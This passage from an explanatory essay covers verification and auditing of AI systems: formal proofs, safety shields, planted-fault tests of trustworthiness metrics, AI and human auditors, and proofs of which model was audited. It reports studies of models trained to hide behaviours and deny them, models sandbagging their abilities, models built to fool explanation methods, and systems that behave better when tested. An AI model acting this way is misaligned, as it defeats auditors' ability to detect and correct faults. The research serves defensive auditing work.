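Proofs about ordinary software avoid this difficulty when the requirement concerns only the program itself. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) reports that its model Claude, in a project with the company Theorem, proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. Such work used to be slow; verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years.

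The libraries come from Google's OSS-Fuzz project, which tests software by running test programs on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs and watching for crashes. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the new proofs cover 239 of these programs and show that each exits normally on every input smaller than 64 MB, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. Smith (2026) puts the proofs' total length at 180 million lines in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*.

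A memory error is defined exactly as a read or write at an address the program is not permitted to use. Because both the addresses and the permissions are numbers inside the computer, recognising a memory error doesn't require a trained network.

The proofs have limits of their own:

- They cover the parts of each library that the test programs use, and no inputs of 64 MB or more.
- They assume a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor and the Linux operating system. If a real machine behaves differently, the guarantee may not hold.
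- They show that the programs don't crash, which is different from showing that the output is right. A library that decoded every photograph as a black rectangle could meet the requirement.

Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the hard part becomes choosing the requirement, the model and the assumptions. They work for a verification company, so they have an interest in this view, but the black photographs illustrate why it is plausible.

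Keles (2026) also complains in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* that the word "verified" covers very different things. For example, *Forethought* (2026), which describes a hybrid system of small language models and ordinary code, uses "verification" to mean automatic checks on each component plus testing, and states that this is not a proof of the whole system. An auditor who reads that a product is verified should ask exactly which requirement was verified and for what range of inputs.

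### Blocking forbidden actions while the system runs

Developers can add a small program, called a shield, that checks each action a network chooses and blocks the unsafe ones, instead of proving that the network always chooses a safe action. In a related design, called Simplex, a monitor switches from a complex learned controller to a simpler, verified one when it detects danger. Zheng and colleagues recommend both designs for vehicles and robots, because the shield, the monitor and the simple controller are much easier to verify than a large neural network.

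Suppose a car travels at 15 metres per second (54 km/h). Its brakes take effect after 0.2 seconds and then reduce its speed by 6 metres per second every second. The stopping distance is:

15 × 0.2 + 15²/(2 × 6) = 3 + 18.75 = 21.75 metres

If the distance sensor is wrong by at most one metre, a shield can guarantee a stop by braking as soon as the measured distance to an obstacle falls to 22.75 metres, whatever the neural network outputs. The proof takes a few lines and holds for any network.

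The proof assumes that the sensor detects the obstacle, that the obstacle doesn't move towards the car or appear suddenly at close range, and that the brakes work as specified. On ice, the car might slow by only 2 metres per second every second, and its stopping distance would be 59.25 metres. The proof would still be valid, but it would not apply to that road.

Critics can fairly object that most of the difficulty lies in these assumptions. If a shield relies on the car's camera to detect pedestrians and the camera misses one, the shield will not intervene to protect that person, so it fails in the same situation as the network it is supposed to guard against.

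Supporters have a good partial answer, which is to state the requirement in physical terms. A radar can measure the distance to a solid object without classifying it, so the shield doesn't need a definition of "pedestrian". However, the car may brake for a cardboard box. The approach also doesn't help with red lights, which are defined by their meaning in traffic law rather than by distance, so the shield has to rely on a classifier to identify them.

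Zheng and colleagues propose writing such dependencies down as contracts. A contract might limit the perception component's error to one metre in daylight and dry weather, and the proof about braking would assume that limit. Developers could then replace the component with a new version that meets the same contract without repeating the rest of the proof. When the conditions don't hold, the component should report "unknown" so that the car can slow down or hand over control.

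An assumption about a learned component will usually hold only with some probability. If the error stays below one metre in 99.9% of images, the assumption could fail about 36 times an hour in a car that makes 36,000 decisions an hour. Most of those failures would be harmless, because there is usually nothing 22 metres ahead, but the guarantee is no longer absolute. How often the failures matter depends on whether they tend to occur when there is an obstacle, and only tests can show that.

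A proof can therefore support a safety claim about a physical system if the claim includes the proof's assumptions and there is evidence for each one. Zheng and colleagues present their proposal as a research agenda and include the accuracy of the symbolic description of the world among the open problems. Al-Refai and colleagues found that AI agents for power grids, vehicles, computing centres and communication networks make only limited use of formal verification and run-time monitoring.

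A shield can also help auditors by logging every action it blocks and the measurements that led it to do so. This would help an investigator find near misses among thousands of ordinary decisions. The shield can also log whether the proof's assumptions held. If the car brakes hard but slows by only 2 metres per second every second, less than the proof assumed, the log will show that the proof did not apply on that stretch of road, even if the car stopped in time.

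## Tests that a trustworthiness metric would have to pass

Auditors can get raw evidence from a shield's log, but buyers and regulators often want a single score for how trustworthy a system is. Researchers can test such a score by planting a known fault in a system and checking whether the score changes.

### Two cars with the same accuracy

Suppose a test team builds two self-driving cars with the DeepProbLog design. Car A has a good concept extractor. Car B is a copy, except that the team has swapped the extractor's "pedestrian" and "red light" outputs. The swap doesn't change any decision, so both cars have the same label accuracy and always comply with the rule. But car B's log records the wrong reason for every stop, except when there is both a pedestrian and a red light. A metric that gives both cars the same score can't support a claim of auditability.

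Swapped concepts violate only one of the five premises behind that claim. The team can plant a fault for each of the others:

- **Side channel:** a second network decides when to stop by watching the brake lights of the car in front. The log shows the correct concepts next to its decisions.
- **Mistranslated rule:** the policy lets a police officer wave cars through a red light, but the formal rule leaves out this exception.
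- **Replaced trace:** the log copies its trace from another image that led to the same decision. A stop for a pedestrian might come with the trace "red light: yes, pedestrian: no, therefore stop".
- **Overlong trace:** the log surrounds the two relevant facts with thousands of true but irrelevant ones, so nobody can check it in the time available.

### Which metrics can respond to which faults

The table shows which common metrics could respond to each fault. The entries come from reasoning about how the metrics work, not from an experiment. "Rare cases" means the score changes only if the test includes unusual situations, such as a red light on an empty road or a police officer directing traffic.

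| Metric | Side channel | Swapped concepts | Mistranslated rule | Replaced trace | Overlong trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label accuracy | rare cases | no | rare cases | no | no |
| Rule compliance | rare cases | no | no | no | no |
| Agreement among copies with the same fault | no | no | no | no | no |
| Fidelity of the logged rules | rare cases | no | no | no | no |
| Concept accuracy | no | yes | no | if taken from the log | no |
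| Response to interventions | yes | no | no | if combined with the log | no |
| Auditors' detection rate | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |

Measuring concept accuracy can expose a replaced trace only if testers compare the logged concepts with the true ones, because the extractor's outputs are correct. An intervention can also expose it. Suppose the log lists a red light and no pedestrian, although the car stopped for a pedestrian. If a tester sets "red light" to "no", the log implies that the car should drive on, but it stays stopped.

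None of the automatic metrics reliably detects the mistranslated rule, because most of them use the formal rule as the standard. Label accuracy can detect it if someone writes test cases directly from the policy and includes its exceptions.

The detection rate is the share of planted faults that auditors find. It can reflect every fault if the auditors have the images and the original policy and can rerun the system. To test the effect of an overlong trace, researchers can give two groups the same wrong decision, one group with a short trace and the other with a long one, and compare how often each finds the mistake.

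Agreement does worst on these tests, including agreement between AI auditors. *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?* (2026) reports that two AI auditors reached the same verdict on 46 of 57 proofs. Neither people nor a formal proof checker established which proofs were correct, so the auditors may have agreed on some wrong verdicts.

### Metrics that failed such tests

The best-known precedent is a test of saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered to a network. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, which destroys what it has learned. A map that explains the network should then change a great deal. Simple gradient maps and GradCAM passed this test. Maps from Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM hardly changed, although they still looked convincing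 because they traced the edges of objects.

However, the choice of task can affect the result. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images that contained several objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided Backpropagation also passed the sanity checks on these images. A metric should therefore be tested against each planted fault on several tasks.

Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, tested the metrics themselves. They started with explanations in the form of curves, which show how a model's output changes with each feature, such as income. They then damaged the curves, either by adding noise or by shuffling their values so that high incomes might get the effect of low ones. A good metric should score the original above the damaged version. The table shows how often each metric did so on 13 real datasets,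 where guessing would give 50%:

| Metric | Mild noise | Shuffled values | Average over all damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness correlation | 94.0% | 99.8% | 98.0% |
| Selbæk and Hammer's own metric | 93.2% | 99.5% | 96.7% |
| Max-sensitivity | 95.7% | 95.6% | 95.8% |
| Infidelity | 75.7% | 34.7% | 73.8% |
| Sparseness | 36.8% | 29.1% | 34.6% |
| Complexity | 34.1% | 28.3% | 32.4% |

Sparseness and complexity measure how much an explanation concentrates on a few features. Noise can increase that concentration by exaggerating one feature at random, so an explanation damaged by noise often scores better than the original. Anyone who treats these two scores as evidence of faithfulness will often choose the worse explanation.

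The closest match to the two cars comes from Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*. They edited language models so that two versions gave the same answer for different reasons. Asked whether Paris is the capital of France, both versions answer "no", one because it now takes Berlin to be the capital and the other because it takes London to be. Each version's explanation is therefore unfaithful to the other version. Zaman and Srivastava measure how often a metric gives the faithful explanation the higher score:

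D = P(score of u > score of v, given that u is more faithful than v)

Here u and v are two explanations of the same answer, and random guessing scores 0.5. In tests on four tasks with two small language models, all seven metrics tested often did no better than guessing. Metrics that gave graded scores did better than those that gave only a yes or no.

The same measure would work for the cars. If a metric scores car A higher in all five independently trained pairs, luck is an unlikely explanation, since guessing would produce that result only 1 time in 32.

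A random baseline is another useful control. Sparse autoencoders break down a network's internal activity into features that people can try to name. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) compared fully trained autoencoders with versions that had some parts fixed at or near random values. The partly random versions scored 0.87 on interpretability, compared with 0.90 for the fully trained ones, and 0.73 on a test of editing the network's knowledge, compared with 0.72.

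Korznikov and colleagues also created artificial data with 3,200 known features. In the more realistic of two settings, three of four designs recovered only 7% to 9% of these features while accounting for 71% of the variation in the data. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) found that interpretability scores can be similar for a trained language model and one with random weights. Anyone who proposes a metric for hybrid systems should therefore also report its score for an untrained extractor.

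Metrics can also raise false alarms, as when the automatic judges used by Zhang and colleagues rejected some faithful translations. A test that includes only faulty systems would not reveal this problem.

### Experiments in which auditors look for planted faults

A good score on a metric doesn't guarantee that people will find a system's faults. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) trained a classifier on pictures that showed every bird against the sky and every dog in a bamboo forest. The classifier learned the backgrounds, and the explanation methods they tested highlighted those backgrounds correctly.

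In a separate part of the study, 54 people judged dog-breed classifiers, some with planted faults, and rated each one's readiness for sale from 1 to 5. With three kinds of explanation, the median ratings were 4, 4 and 3 for a sound classifier and 2, 2 and 3 for one that relied on the background. Some participants still recommended the one that relied on the background. Participants rejected a classifier trained on wrong labels more firmly, mostly because they could see that its predictions were wrong. Swapped concepts would be harder to find, since the car's decisions stay correct.

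More recent exercises use AI auditors. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 language models, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, and to deny it when asked. Another language model, the auditor, questioned each one and submitted ten guesses. At least one guess was right in 35.5% of attempts when the auditor could only chat with the model, and in 58.0% when it also had the best additional tool. Some tools that produced relevant evidence didn't raise the success rate, because the auditor used them too little, followed false leads or misread their output. The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, so current models may do better.

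Human teams have had mixed results. According to Sheshadri and colleagues, three of four teams found a hidden objective in a 2025 exercise. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a later exercise by the UK AI Security Institute and partners, in which a team looking for models that hid their abilities correctly classified only one of five at first and two of five with more tools.

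An AI assistant can help people search a long record. In *DiscoveryAgent*, Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026) built a research system that logs every step and planted errors in its claims. An AI auditor with access to the log found the errors with an F1 score of 96.5%. In a separate study, the share of reported findings that matched planted errors was nine times as high among people with an AI assistant that could search the log as among people who had only the paper and the code. That comparison doesn't separate the effect of the assistant from that of the log.

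In *TRUST* (2025), 15 doctoral students audited written reasoning for ten mathematics problems. The students scored an F1 of 0.77 on their own, and a combination of people, language models and automatic checks scored 0.89, but ten problems are too few for a firm conclusion.

Hybrid systems have been tested less directly. rsbench, by Bortolotti and colleagues, provides tasks with known concepts, so swaps are easy to plant there. *SymDiag* (2026) evaluates a hybrid checker that translates a language model's reasoning into Prolog. At first, 46.6% of its runs failed, including 20.1% because of invalid Prolog. Rounds of automatic repair raised the share that passed from 53.4% to 81.4%. These figures measure how often the checker runs successfully, but not how often a valid translation has the wrong meaning. Neither project gave auditors a hybrid system's records with all five faults planted.

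### What to compare with, and how many trials to run

Suppose auditors find 80% of the planted faults in a hybrid system. To find out whether the logic deserves the credit, researchers need to run the same test on at least three other systems:

- **The same network without the rules.** This comparison measures the gain over the neural part alone that Agiollo and Omicini ask for.
- **A current language model with a full log.** If auditors find 78% of its faults, good record-keeping probably explains most of the hybrid's result.
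- **A plain rule engine.** People enter the concepts by hand, so the difference from the hybrid shows how much the extractor's mistakes cost.

*AUDITFLOW* (2026) checks financial reports with symbolic tools. It got 87.7% of cases right, compared with 68.6% for a single AI agent with the same language model and tools. Because both had the same tools, the difference is evidence for AUDITFLOW's audit procedure, in which several AI auditors investigate and another reviews their reports. It doesn't show how much the symbolic tools contributed.

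Small tests give very imprecise results. If auditors find eight of ten faults, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 49% to 94%. With 80 of 100, the range narrows to between 71% and 87%. To compare two systems, a common rule of thumb for the number of trials per system is:

n ≈ 7.84 × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)]/(p − q)²

Here p and q are the two detection rates. The constant gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level. Distinguishing 80% from 60% takes about 80 independent trials per system, and 70% from 60% takes about 350. A thousand decisions by one car with swapped concepts don't count as a thousand trials, because they all share one fault. Taylor and colleagues acknowledge that their ten models and one team are too few to estimate a detection rate.

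The test must also include sound systems and ordinary decisions. Suppose 1% of 10,000 decisions are wrong, and auditors flag 90% of the wrong ones and 5% of the correct ones. They catch 90 mistakes and raise 495 false alarms, so about 15% of their flags are correct. *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* (2021) criticises studies that show people only examples containing a fault, since finding those examples is part of the job. It also recommends measuring how quickly people find the fault.

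The developer shouldn't run the test alone, because it benefits from a good score. A regulator or an independent laboratory could plant the faults and keep the list secret. A separate group of working auditors could then search for the faults, with the same deadlines and access as in a real audit.

### Assurance cases and testing standards

An assurance case is a structured argument that ties each claim about a system to the evidence for it. Safety engineers use such cases because a long list of test results doesn't explain what the results are supposed to establish. For the car, the main claim might be that an outside auditor can find improper stops on city streets in daylight. It would rest on narrower claims:

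| Claim | Possible evidence |
|---|---|
| Nothing bypasses the concepts. | Interventions that reveal a planted side channel and find none in the real car |
| "Pedestrian" means pedestrian. | Concept labels on new images, with separate scores for night, rain and crowds |
| The rules express the policy. | Test cases by people who know the policy and haven't seen the formal rules |
| The log records what happened. | Reruns of randomly chosen decisions |
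| Auditors can find mistakes. | A blind test with planted faults and sound controls |

Laying out the evidence like this makes it harder to use a rule-compliance score to support a claim about concepts. But the people who write the case usually want the system to pass and can leave out unfavourable evidence. An independent reviewer should therefore ask what result would have refuted each claim, and whether anyone looked for it.

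Existing guidance supports parts of this approach. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published the first version of its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in 2023. The framework recommends that organisations regularly check whether their metrics are appropriate and involve independent assessors or internal experts who weren't the system's main developers, but it leaves the choice of tests to the organisations.

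The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) has more specific standards. ISO/IEC TS 4213, from 2022, covers how to measure the performance of machine-learning classifiers. Performance scores based on the labels "stop" and "go" would be the same for car A and car B. ISO 21448, a road-vehicle standard, addresses hazards that arise even when no component has failed, such as a camera that can't recognise pedestrians in fog. According to Al-Refai and colleagues, the standard emphasises defining the conditions in which a system may operate, detecting when it has left them, and switching to safe behaviour. An assurance case should state the same conditions, because a test in daylight is poor evidence of how the system will perform in fog.

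Al-Refai and colleagues also propose a shared framework modelled on the graded certification used in aviation and car safety. For auditability, a regulator could require a higher detection rate for a braking system than for a shop's refund system.

### Proving which model the auditor tested

Test results are useless if the operator shows auditors one model and deploys another. A zero-knowledge proof can establish that a particular computation took place without revealing the private data in it. Scaramuzza, Cordeiro Ferreira and colleagues (2025), in *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything*, apply this technique to audits. In simplified form, the operator proves that it knows a secret w for which:

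C(x, w) = y

C is the computation written as additions and multiplications, x is the public input, w contains the model's private numbers, and y is the output. The operator first commits to an approved model with a kind of digital fingerprint. It can then prove that this model produced a given output from a given input. The auditor can verify the proof without seeing the model.

In principle, the proof could also cover the inference layer, once someone has compiled the rules into a circuit. That would rule out a replaced trace but would not reveal swapped concepts, because the approved model might already contain the swap. Scaramuzza and colleagues leave auditors to judge whether the proven properties satisfy the regulations.

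In the Volkswagen scandal of 2015, software made cars behave differently during emissions tests. A proof that the deployed model is the one audited would expose an operator who swaps models after the audit, but not an approved model that recognises tests and behaves better during them. To detect such a model, auditors need test inputs that look like ordinary use.

Full proofs take a lot of computation, so Scaramuzza and colleagues recommend them mainly for audits on demand. Methods that need less computation rely on secure hardware or check only a random sample of decisions. Suppose an operator has to prove 1% of its decisions and can't predict which ones. If it secretly uses another model for 300 decisions, the chance that at least one falls into the sample is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%.

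### Objections to planted-fault tests

A test needs relatively few concept labels, though developers may object that they cost too much. Labeling 21 concepts in each of 1,000 images takes about 29 hours at five seconds per label. If pedestrians appear in 5% of the images, the sample will contain only 50 images of them, so testers should add more images of rare but important concepts. The expense seems modest for a car maker but could burden a small company that needs a doctor or lawyer to label its concepts.

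A more serious objection is that planted faults may not resemble real ones. In AuditBench, the way faults were planted made a large difference. The average success rate across tools was 51.3% for models that learned their behaviour from written descriptions, but 22.2% for models that learned it from example conversations and were trained more strongly not to confess. Auditors who expect a particular fault also have an unrealistic advantage. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022) reports that explanations often help people confirm a misleading pattern they already suspect, but seem to work poorly when the pattern is unexpected.

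Testers can reduce this problem by planting each fault in several ways, reporting the worst result and keeping the type of fault secret. They can also collect faults that arise naturally, such as the swapped digits in van Krieken and colleagues' training runs. Even an unrealistic test can disqualify a metric, because a metric that misses a complete swap of two concepts is unlikely to detect a subtle confusion between them. Passing such a test is weaker evidence than failing it, since real faults may be harder to find.

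Developers can also train their systems to pass a published test. *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* (2025) describes models designed to fool two popular explanation methods, LIME and SHAP. The models also fooled two metrics for judging explanations, because those metrics reward nearly the same thing as the methods do. An independent laboratory can make this harder by publishing its procedure and old faults while keeping the current images and faults secret. But outsiders then can't check the current test for errors until the laboratory retires it.

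Some preparation for the test is welcome. If a developer labels more concepts because it expects a test for swaps, the extractor will probably improve on the road too. But memorising the labels of the published test images improves only the score, and testers can detect this by using new images.
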